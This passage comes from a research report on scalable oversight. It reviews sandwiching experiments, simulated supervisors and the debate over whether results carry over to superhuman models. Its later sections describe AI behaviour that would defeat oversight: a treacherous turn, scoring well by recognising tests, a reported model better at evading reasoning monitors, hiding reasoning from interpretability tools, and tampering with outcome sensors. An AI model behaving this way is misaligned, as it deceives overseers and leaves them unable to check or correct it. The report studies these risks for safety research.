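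A legitimate method that recovered 93% of the gap also relied heavily on the strong model. It searched the model's internal activity, without labels, for a pattern that separated true from false answers. It then used the weak labels to decide which side of the pattern meant "true", to weight the training examples and to guide a first pass of training. This suggests that a supervisor who is right somewhat more often than wrong can be enough if the strong model already represents the answer clearly. But office workers who share a misconception might be wrong more often than right on the questions that matter.

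### Do simulated supervisors make human mistakes?

Dubois and colleagues tested the substitution most directly. They trained models on comparisons by crowd workers and, separately, on comparisons by language models prompted in various ways to simulate raters. They then checked whether the two experiments ranked the training methods in the same order.

The rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when excluding models the researchers had not trained. The simulated raters matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, while another person matched it 66% of the time. The scores differed more. The best training method won 55% of comparisons against a standard model when people supplied the feedback and judged the result, but 47% when language models did both.

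Dubois and colleagues also tried a single GPT-4 rater with a fixed prompt. It agreed with people more often than their full pool of raters did, but it was seriously misleading about training. When people supplied the ratings, models improved for a while and then got worse as they optimised harder against the reward model. Models trained with the GPT-4 rater showed no such decline, so a team relying on that rater would have concluded that it could safely keep training for much longer.

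The researchers suspected that the GPT-4 rater was too consistent. On their measure of variability, people scored 0.35 and GPT-4 only 0.10. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts and reversed a random quarter of the training labels. The decline then appeared, as it had with people. But a model trained on this noisier, more realistic feedback did no better with human judges than one that had received no feedback (43% against 44%). A model trained on the single GPT-4 rater reached 50%.

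This is good evidence that simulation can rank training methods for simple instructions, but it doesn't cover sandwiching. The simulated raters were much more capable than the model in training, and the standard was crowd workers' preferences. Nobody checked whether simulated and human raters overlooked the same expert-level errors.

#### Agreement can hide differences in behaviour

Other comparisons also show why agreement with people is not enough. In *EuroExec* (2026), a DeepSeek model's ratings of work on business tasks correlated more strongly with human ratings than people's ratings did with one another. But the model scored the best work higher than people did and the worst work lower, and this wider spread strengthened the correlation. A simulated supervisor like this would give a clearer training signal than people do.

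*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that some language models agreed with people about the quality of debate speeches as well as people agreed with one another. But the strong models tended to give lower scores. If a simulated office worker stopped training once the average rating reached 4 out of 5, this strictness alone would add extra rounds.

A simulated judge can also be too accurate to stand in for a human one. For *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave a language model nearly the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions looked more like those of a group of students. The model therefore imitated the judges poorly, though it is debatable whether it was a better judge.

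In a study by Rahman and colleagues, lay judges who read debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time, and a language model with no special instructions was right 69.8% of the time. When the researchers gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people, accuracy rose to 78.5%. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for supervising advanced models, but as substitutes for people, these models were about 8 points too accurate.

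Simulated supervisors can also be less accurate than the people they stand in for. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people were more accurate than the language-model judges under every method. Carro and colleagues report a similar result in the title of their study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't apply a standard correction to simulated scores.

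#### Persuasion, fatigue and learning

How easily a bad argument persuades someone depends partly on their prior beliefs. Rahman and colleagues recruited people who accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and people who were sceptical of it. Among participants who began with the right answer and then talked to an AI consultant that argued for the wrong one, 39.5% of the mainstream group still gave the right answer, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. A simulated supervisor would need to reproduce this difference, as well as the average, to show which office workers a persuasive adviser would mislead.

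Fatigue is hard to imitate with random errors. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random affects long and short answers equally, while a tired office worker probably makes more mistakes on long answers and late in the day. An adviser could learn from the tired worker that its errors at the end of a long answer are not penalized, which it would not learn from random reversals.

People also learn between rounds, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants seemed to do after seeing how their earlier code performed. The supervisors in the Codenames experiments never change, and a language model with fixed weights starts each batch afresh unless researchers give it a record of earlier ones. A simulation without such a record could make a method look weaker than it is, because real office workers might learn to recognize the adviser's tricks.

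#### Models that share mistakes

A simulated supervisor and the model it supervises have often been trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, much as Cohen's kappa does. It accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and the probability each model assigns to every option.

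Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from theirs. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable models' mistakes were more alike.

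Twenty simulated office workers built from one model therefore vary much less than twenty real ones. If the model treats a medical myth as fact, all twenty will approve it. Real office workers believe myths too, but not necessarily the same ones.

Shared mistakes could make simulations too pessimistic, since a supervisor with different blind spots would teach the student more. Burns and colleagues warn that their own results may be too optimistic, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and could easily learn to reproduce human errors. The errors of a small language model seem harder to copy, and larger students in their experiments reproduced fewer of them. By contrast, the health adviser was trained on many posts by people who take antibiotics for colds, so it could learn that mistake from a few ratings.

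### Where simulation saves work and where people are needed

Simulation is well suited to finding out how bad supervision can get before a method stops working. Suppose simulated office workers approve 80% of right answers, and researchers vary their false positive rate. If they settle ties with a coin toss, they will prefer a right answer to a wrong one in these shares of cases:

| False positive rate | Right answer chosen |
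|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% |

With simulated supervisors, researchers can train a separate adviser at each false positive rate, first with errors scattered at random and then with the same number of errors concentrated on a few shared myths. This would be far too expensive with people. If a method improves the adviser up to a false positive rate of 65% and fails above that, the researchers then need to measure the rate for real office workers. They can estimate it to within about 7 percentage points by having the workers judge 200 wrong answers. They would have to repeat the measurement on answers from the trained adviser.

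Simulation can also screen out methods that fail for reasons unrelated to human psychology. In the Codenames experiments, an obvious reward scheme for consultancy gave the model credit for all its target words if the supervisor accepted them and nothing otherwise. The model learned to avoid risk by aiming at one word at a time. The researchers found this fault and fixed it with a more complicated reward, without recruiting anyone.

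A method that scores poorly with simulated supervisors may still deserve a trial with people, because people have outperformed language-model judges in some debates. If a method does well, researchers should have people supervise at least one complete training run and compare the whole course of training with the simulation, as Dubois and colleagues did. Only a trial with people can show whether they would be misled by the adviser's arguments, learn from earlier rounds or stop at a sensible point. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their own approach in a similar way, by having third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models.

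## Does success below expert level carry over to models beyond every expert?

Every test described so far needs a way to tell whether the model did well, such as a panel of clinicians or an answer key. But researchers want oversight methods for models that nobody can check this way, so a good test result helps them only if it carries over to those models.

In 2021 Cotra argued, in an appendix to the proposal for sandwiching, that such results had a good chance of carrying over, at least for a short distance. The argument has four premises:

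1. Non-experts who use the method train a model about as well as experts would, although no expert knowledge enters the inner loop or the tools.
2. The same method does this in several unrelated fields.
3. It does this for supervisors at several levels of ability.
4. Nothing the method depends on changes when a model goes from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them.

If all four premises are true, the method should keep working just above expert level. Cotra left the fourth implicit. She wrote that, given the other three, there would be "no particular reason" to expect the method to stop working at that point, which leaves critics to supply a reason.

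The argument has some force because the office workers training the health adviser can't tell whether it is slightly worse or slightly better than the best doctor. Either way, it knows far more medicine than they do. If their method really makes no use of doctors, it shouldn't matter how good the doctors are. Cotra concluded that researchers could perhaps do most of the development work while experts can still check it.

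The conclusion covers only models slightly above the experts. To reach models far beyond them, researchers would have to repeat the step many times, without an expert verdict after any repetition. If each step independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that ten steps would all hold would be about 60%. Cotra separately asked researchers to show that human oversight work would not have to grow much if the model became 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times as long to judge. Such evidence would support a longer extrapolation.

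### How well do the premises hold?

No study has yet established that a method works without expert knowledge. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answers, and Zhou and colleagues' simulated users could see the target document. The fourth premise is also weakened because a model can imitate the experts whose writings are in its pretraining text, but an adviser meant to be better than every doctor has nobody to imitate.

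It may also be unclear how much knowledge a model contains. A commenter on Cotra's proposal described two extremes. GPT-3 might contain far more knowledge than its answers showed, or it might contain a stock of plausible medical statements with no way to separate good advice from nonsense. In the second case, only an outside source of truth could help. If the model is below expert level, researchers can have doctors train a copy and see whether a moderate amount of feedback produces much better advice. They can't run this test on a model beyond every expert, so if the office workers get mediocre advice from it, nobody can tell whether their method failed or the model wasn't capable of better.

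Results vary across fields. The best method from Wen and colleagues' AI agents worked far better on new mathematics tasks than on coding tasks. Burns and colleagues' strong models recovered much less of the gap when learning which replies people prefer than on the other language tasks. The supervisors in both studies were simulated.

Testing a method in more fields would help, but the evidence would still be limited. If the method succeeds in five fields out of five, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is still 45% of fields. Even this figure assumes that the five are a random sample of all fields, which they can't be, because sandwiching requires a field that some people have become good at. That usually means people in the field get feedback they can learn from, as surgeons do when they find out whether their patients recover. A field may lack reliable experts because its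 questions rarely get a clear answer, and an oversight method might struggle there for the same reason.

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a related worry in comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Hubinger expected much of the work of making GPT-3 give good medical advice to be engineering specific to medicine, which teaches researchers little about alignment in general. Hubinger preferred to ask people to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that this would encourage them to correct errors that people can already notice, and Hubinger accepted the point. Both wanted techniques that don't depend on the task. If researchers adapt a method to medicine, then to law, then to physics, success in all three is weaker support for the premise about unrelated fields, because they have used a somewhat different method each time.

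The third premise requires results that don't depend much on the supervisors' ability. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, the results depended on it heavily. On language tasks, however, they added an extra term to the training, which showed that a better method can do much to make up for a very weak supervisor. Ability also mattered among people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did.

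Researchers could test this premise by having office workers, nurses and junior doctors each train an adviser with the same method, while senior clinicians provide the expert reference model. If the three groups recover 60%, 62% and 61% of the gap, the method depends little on medical knowledge. If they recover 45%, 60% and 75%, the method depends heavily on that knowledge and would probably do worse as models got further ahead of the people training them. But the test has to be large. With 200 questions per arm, each percentage might have a standard error of about 14 points. Two independent estimates would then have to differ by about 39 points to rule out chance, so researchers could easily mistake the second pattern for the first.

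### The client who can't judge the contract

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that researchers would probably not find such a method soon. He put the chance at 80% that nobody can solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between fields without major conceptual progress on alignment. He still liked the sandwiching proposal because it confronts what he saw as by far the most likely failure, a system that looks good to its human supervisors without being good. He expected any project that judges its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best.

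Cotra answered that this might well be right, but that attempts to solve the problem could produce the conceptual progress, including working algorithms. Wentworth had already said that failed attempts might lead to some of it. They disagreed more about how hard the problem was likely to be. Wentworth worried that if it proved too hard for anyone, the most impressive results would come from projects that had avoided the hard part. Cotra did not expect it to be too hard for everyone, because few people had tried, and thought it could be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard.

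Wentworth replied that people had been trying to solve the sandwiching problem for centuries. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but relies on a lawyer for the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. To solve the problem, the two would have to produce a contract as good as one written by an owner who is also an expert in contract law. Wentworth expected the expert owner to do much better in most cases. He had seen the same thing with product designers who can't program, and with customers who know nothing about mortgages and rely on a well-meaning salesman.

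The usual ways of coping with this problem support his view. Clients rely on licensing exams, professional bodies and second opinions. The expert exclusion rule would forbid all of these because other experts provide them.

Still, the analogy is imperfect. An owner with a lawyer gets a much better contract than an owner without one, so the comparison suggests that non-experts recover some of the gap, but not all of it. Supervisors can also make a hundred copies of a model, ask each a slightly different question and compare the answers, or wipe the model's memory and start again, none of which an owner can do with a lawyer. Wentworth's lawyer fails partly because the owner's wishes are hard to convey. That is a large part of the difficulty when someone commissions a website, but a smaller part when someone asks whether two drugs interact.

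Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that the owner might do as well as the expert after a year spent studying the relevant law. Spending a year on each contract is impractical for a person, but AI systems might do the equivalent by imitating a very large team of people who each think for a short time. Shah spoke of 2^100 (about 10^30) copies of the business owner. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. One person would need years to examine every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, but each copy could check one feature of one neighbourhood, such as safety or price, and pass its judgement to others who compare whole neighbourhoods.

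Wentworth pointed out that this assumes problems can be broken into small parts. Cotra agreed and said the problem that has to be broken down is judging how good the AI's proposed action is.

Wu and colleagues broke up the task, which let labellers supervise summaries of books they hadn't read, but some errors seem to have arisen because the labellers and the model saw only part of each book. Errors also accumulate. If a verdict depends on 200 small judgements that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%. Having several people make each judgement would remove only the mistakes they don't share.

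None of the experiments in this report settles the disagreement between Cotra and Wentworth. To settle it, a study would have to let real non-experts train models in several fields with the same method and compare the results with expert reference models. Wentworth's prediction is also hard to score because it has no deadline and doesn't specify how much conceptual progress counts as major.

### Conditions that might hold only in the experiment

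Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, commented on the same draft as Hubinger. He was more positive about this research than about most other alignment work, and Cotra described his position, with his approval, as "cautious relative optimism". He thought researchers could look for a way to stop a model from fooling people who are easy to fool, while it is still too weak to fool experts. The experts could then provide a useful check on whether the method worked. His conditions were that researchers not try too many times and that the model not be too capable.

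Cotra's extrapolation worried him more. He wanted researchers to state which conditions held in their experiment and might be necessary for its success, and he gave three examples:

- **The model's grasp of human psychology.** The method may have worked because the model could not yet model people in detail. A more capable adviser might predict which argument will reassure a particular office worker.
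- **The amount of optimisation.** A little training against the office workers' ratings may improve the advice, while much more training finds the wrong answers that they approve.
- **The similarity of training and use.** In an experiment, the test questions resemble the practice questions. A very capable system might change the world it operates in, so that the situations it meets no longer resemble those in its training.

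Cotra's fourth premise assumed critics would not have these reasons, which don't depend on any sudden change at the level of the best human expert. A model's ability to predict people might increase smoothly and reach the point where it can reliably mislead office workers either before or after the model surpasses the best doctor. If it happens before, a sandwiching test can reveal the problem while clinicians can still see it, but if it happens after, every test will have gone well by the time the model can mislead them.

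Researchers can vary some of these conditions. They could train one adviser for three rounds and another for thirty, or move from common complaints to rare emergencies, and see when the clinicians start to rate the advice lower. Such experiments would show how quickly performance declines as conditions change, which is better evidence for an extrapolation than several successes under the same conditions.

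#### The same disagreement in 2026

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence. They took turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky first said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence, and Irving raised his hand high.

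But Irving doesn't expect smooth progress from human level to superhuman level. In an interview recorded in June 2026 with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, Cotra's argument is wrong to assume that nothing important changes in that range. Irving can therefore reject both Yudkowsky's pessimism and a simple extrapolation from sandwiching tests.

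Experiments on leading models are limited to systems that are not yet superintelligent, so Resolution plans to add mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that reproduce problems expected above human level. The results would not have to amount to a complete proof of safety, which Resolution does not necessarily aim for. Showing that one family of algorithms fails against a certain obstacle while another still works would help companies decide what to pursue.

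One such obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that even an honest and capable opponent can't find. Irving thinks that scalable oversight experiments since the original paper on the problem have been too weak, in various ways, to detect it. If the questions in a test are too short and simple for anyone to build such an argument, a method will pass whether or not it can handle one.

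Hubinger and Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI summarisation work, have also warned against relying on present success. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. On Christiano's view, an oversight method that turns office workers into better graders would be useful, though perhaps only for a few generations of models.

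### Models that behave well because they are being tested

Cotra considered the objection that a model might behave helpfully during training because it knows it is in training, then cause catastrophic harm once it knows it is not. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn, and the objection applies to nearly all tests of this kind. If the adviser behaved this way, the clinicians' verdict would cover only its behavior when clinicians are likely to be looking.

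Even without a catastrophe, a model's ability to recognise tests can greatly inflate its score. An adviser might recognise 80% of the sealed questions as tests and give acceptable answers to 80% of those, but to only 30% of the rest. Clinicians would then accept 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of its answers. If it mistook 5% of everyday questions for tests, its acceptance rate in everyday use would be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 33%. Doctors can discover this gap by grading a sample of ordinary conversations while they still know more than the adviser, but they can't do so reliably once it knows more than any of them.

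Cotra acknowledged that the proposed projects had a weakness: they were not designed to bring out or correct treachery, and she was very uncertain how much they would help with it. But she argued that no other research at the time addressed treachery directly in an equally practical way. She also expected small-scale treachery to appear before large-scale treachery, so researchers who understood how models learn could look for it in the tasks most likely to produce it. She thought a significant part of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures, which sandwiching does address.

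By late 2026 there was some evidence that models were getting better at recognising tests. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it, so the finding doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was treacherous. But it does mean that researchers can no longer assume a model treats their questions as ordinary ones.

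Success with a model too weak to recognise that it is being tested doesn't show that the oversight method would work on more capable models that would recognise the test. If the tested model does recognise it, the method may still fail on that same model in ordinary use. Yudkowsky had this problem in mind in 2021, when he specified that the system should not anticipate the people who will check its answers.

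Researchers can ease the dilemma by mixing the sealed questions into the adviser's everyday work, so that nothing marks them as a test. They can also compare its answers to the same question with and without signs that a doctor is reading. A difference would be an example of the small-scale treachery Cotra expected. But finding no difference is only weak evidence against such treachery if the model is good enough to detect that the comparison is another test.

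### Where can experts still judge?

Sandwiching also needs tasks on which models have not yet passed the experts, and these are becoming scarce much faster in some fields than in others. FrontierMath is a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), a review of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd wrote that he had expected models to reach 32% on it by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

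FrontierMath is therefore nearly unusable for sandwiching. Expert supervision could raise a 94% score by at most 6 points, which is too small a gap for a reliable comparison. Lay supervisors would also add little, because a program can mark the answers, just as it can score a game of Go.

On the Remote Labor Index, the professional's work was still better in nearly 59% of projects, so a comparison is still possible. Some of those projects will be unsuitable because the model can't do them. But the best score rose by about 3 points a month over those 13 months, and at the same pace it would pass 80% in about another year. A team that spends a year recruiting participants and training models could find that its experts no longer do better work than the model.

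Experts can judge work they couldn't do themselves. A commenter on Cotra's proposal gave the example of a room-temperature superconductor. A model could hardly fool people into thinking a proposed material works, because chemists could make it and measure it. The commenter expected that answers that look good would usually be good in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but less often in biology and least often in questions about society.

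Even in physics, people can use measurements to answer only the questions they think to ask. Wentworth gave the example of a design for a fusion power generator. Engineers could confirm that it produces power, but the person who requested it may also want a generator that nobody can turn into a bomb, and may not know enough to ask about that. The experts in a sandwiching test need to understand enough to think of such questions as well as answer them.

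Other work can't be checked by measurement or proof. This includes philosophy, forecasts about the distant future, some political arguments and parts of alignment research itself. People have to evaluate such work mostly by thinking about it, and experts in these areas have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. If a model trained by non-experts wrote about whether an oversight method will work on superintelligence, two well-informed panels could reach opposite verdicts on its answer. Supervisors most need help with tasks like this because they have no other check, but expert verdicts are also least reliable on them.

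Sandwiching works best between these extremes, on tasks that no program can grade but that experts can judge with reasonable agreement in about an hour. How experts compare with models already varies across these tasks. When Recchia and colleagues tested who could find flaws, experts roughly matched the best model in surgery, but a single clinician did far worse than the model on medical exam questions.

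Researchers can test older or smaller models that experts still outperform. Such tests will always be possible, and they are cheap to run. But each year researchers would have to extrapolate further, from a model that cannot recognise a test or tailor an argument to its reader to one that perhaps can do both.

### What could replace the expert comparison?

Cotra suggested three ways to check a method when no person is better than the model, using the example of a model that picks stocks better than any hedge fund analyst.

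#### Assisted experts against assisted lay people

Analysts train one copy of the model and ordinary people train another, both with the best available aids. If the method makes the supervisors' own expertise unnecessary, the two models should behave alike. A large difference would show that their expertise still matters, and nobody needs to know the right answers to make the comparison.

Similar behaviour is much harder to interpret. If both groups rely on the same AI critic and it misses an accounting trick, both models will recommend the same bad companies. Below expert level, researchers can catch this by having experts train a third copy of the model in their own way, since that copy may do better than the other two. Above expert level, the third copy could be just as wrong. The comparison can therefore show that a method depends on expertise, but it can't confirm that a method draws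 out all of the model's knowledge.

The result would be more convincing if the two groups used different aids, with critics that separate teams built from different models. Agreement between the groups would then be less likely to come from a shared mistake, although Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable.

#### Later outcomes

People often recognise a good decision in hindsight. Researchers could train one copy of the stock model on the assisted supervisors' feedback and another on data showing which stocks rose over a year. The second copy would replace the expert reference model, so researchers could again calculate the share of the gap recovered. They would have to test both copies on a later period and start from a model whose pretraining text ends before that period begins.

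With stocks, the gap would be small and the outcomes noisy. Suppose the starting model's picks beat the market 50% of the time, the supervised copy's 52% and the hindsight-trained copy's 54%. The supervisors have then recovered half the gap. But even with 10,000 independent picks for each model, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 20% to 80%. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so 10,000 real picks would contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones. Medical outcomes would be clearer for some advice, such as whether a rash is contagious, but would take longer to appear for the rest.

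Outcomes also can't reveal a rare disaster until it happens. Cotra found it frightening to rely on outcomes to train superhuman models, and proposed using them only as a check during research. A sufficiently capable model could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes, so this substitute would fail with the models that most need checking.

#### Looking inside the model

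Researchers could also try to learn why a model chose an answer by studying its internal workings. Cotra proposed starting with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human. If professional players learned something new about Go from a tool for examining the program, they could confirm it by winning more games. Analysts could later use similar tools on the stock-picking model to judge whether it was trying to pick the best stocks.

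This approach has the advantage of not relying on the model's own explanations, which training may have made persuasive. Shah made the related point that, during training, people who can see how a model reasons can reward it for reaching the right answer for the right reason.

But relying on the tools also means extrapolating from models whose reasoning people can check to models whose reasoning they can't. This can fail, as it did in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment, where the detector worked on a model deliberately trained to write bad code but hardly at all on the model trained by RLHF.

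A sufficiently capable model might also hide its reasoning from the tools. Yudkowsky compared the tools to warning lights that would stay on a little longer than other signs of trouble. A model can mislead people through what it says before it can hide its reasoning from the tools. Hubinger thought people have already lost once a model is actively trying to deceive the tools, and he wanted to use them earlier, during training, to keep such a model from developing.

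Cotra was wary of that plan because a model rewarded for looking good to the tools may learn to look good without being good, as it can with human raters. Hubinger considered this risk manageable because the training process is too simple to outwit a good overseer, though a deceptive model might be able to. Yudkowsky predicted doom but gave no argument.
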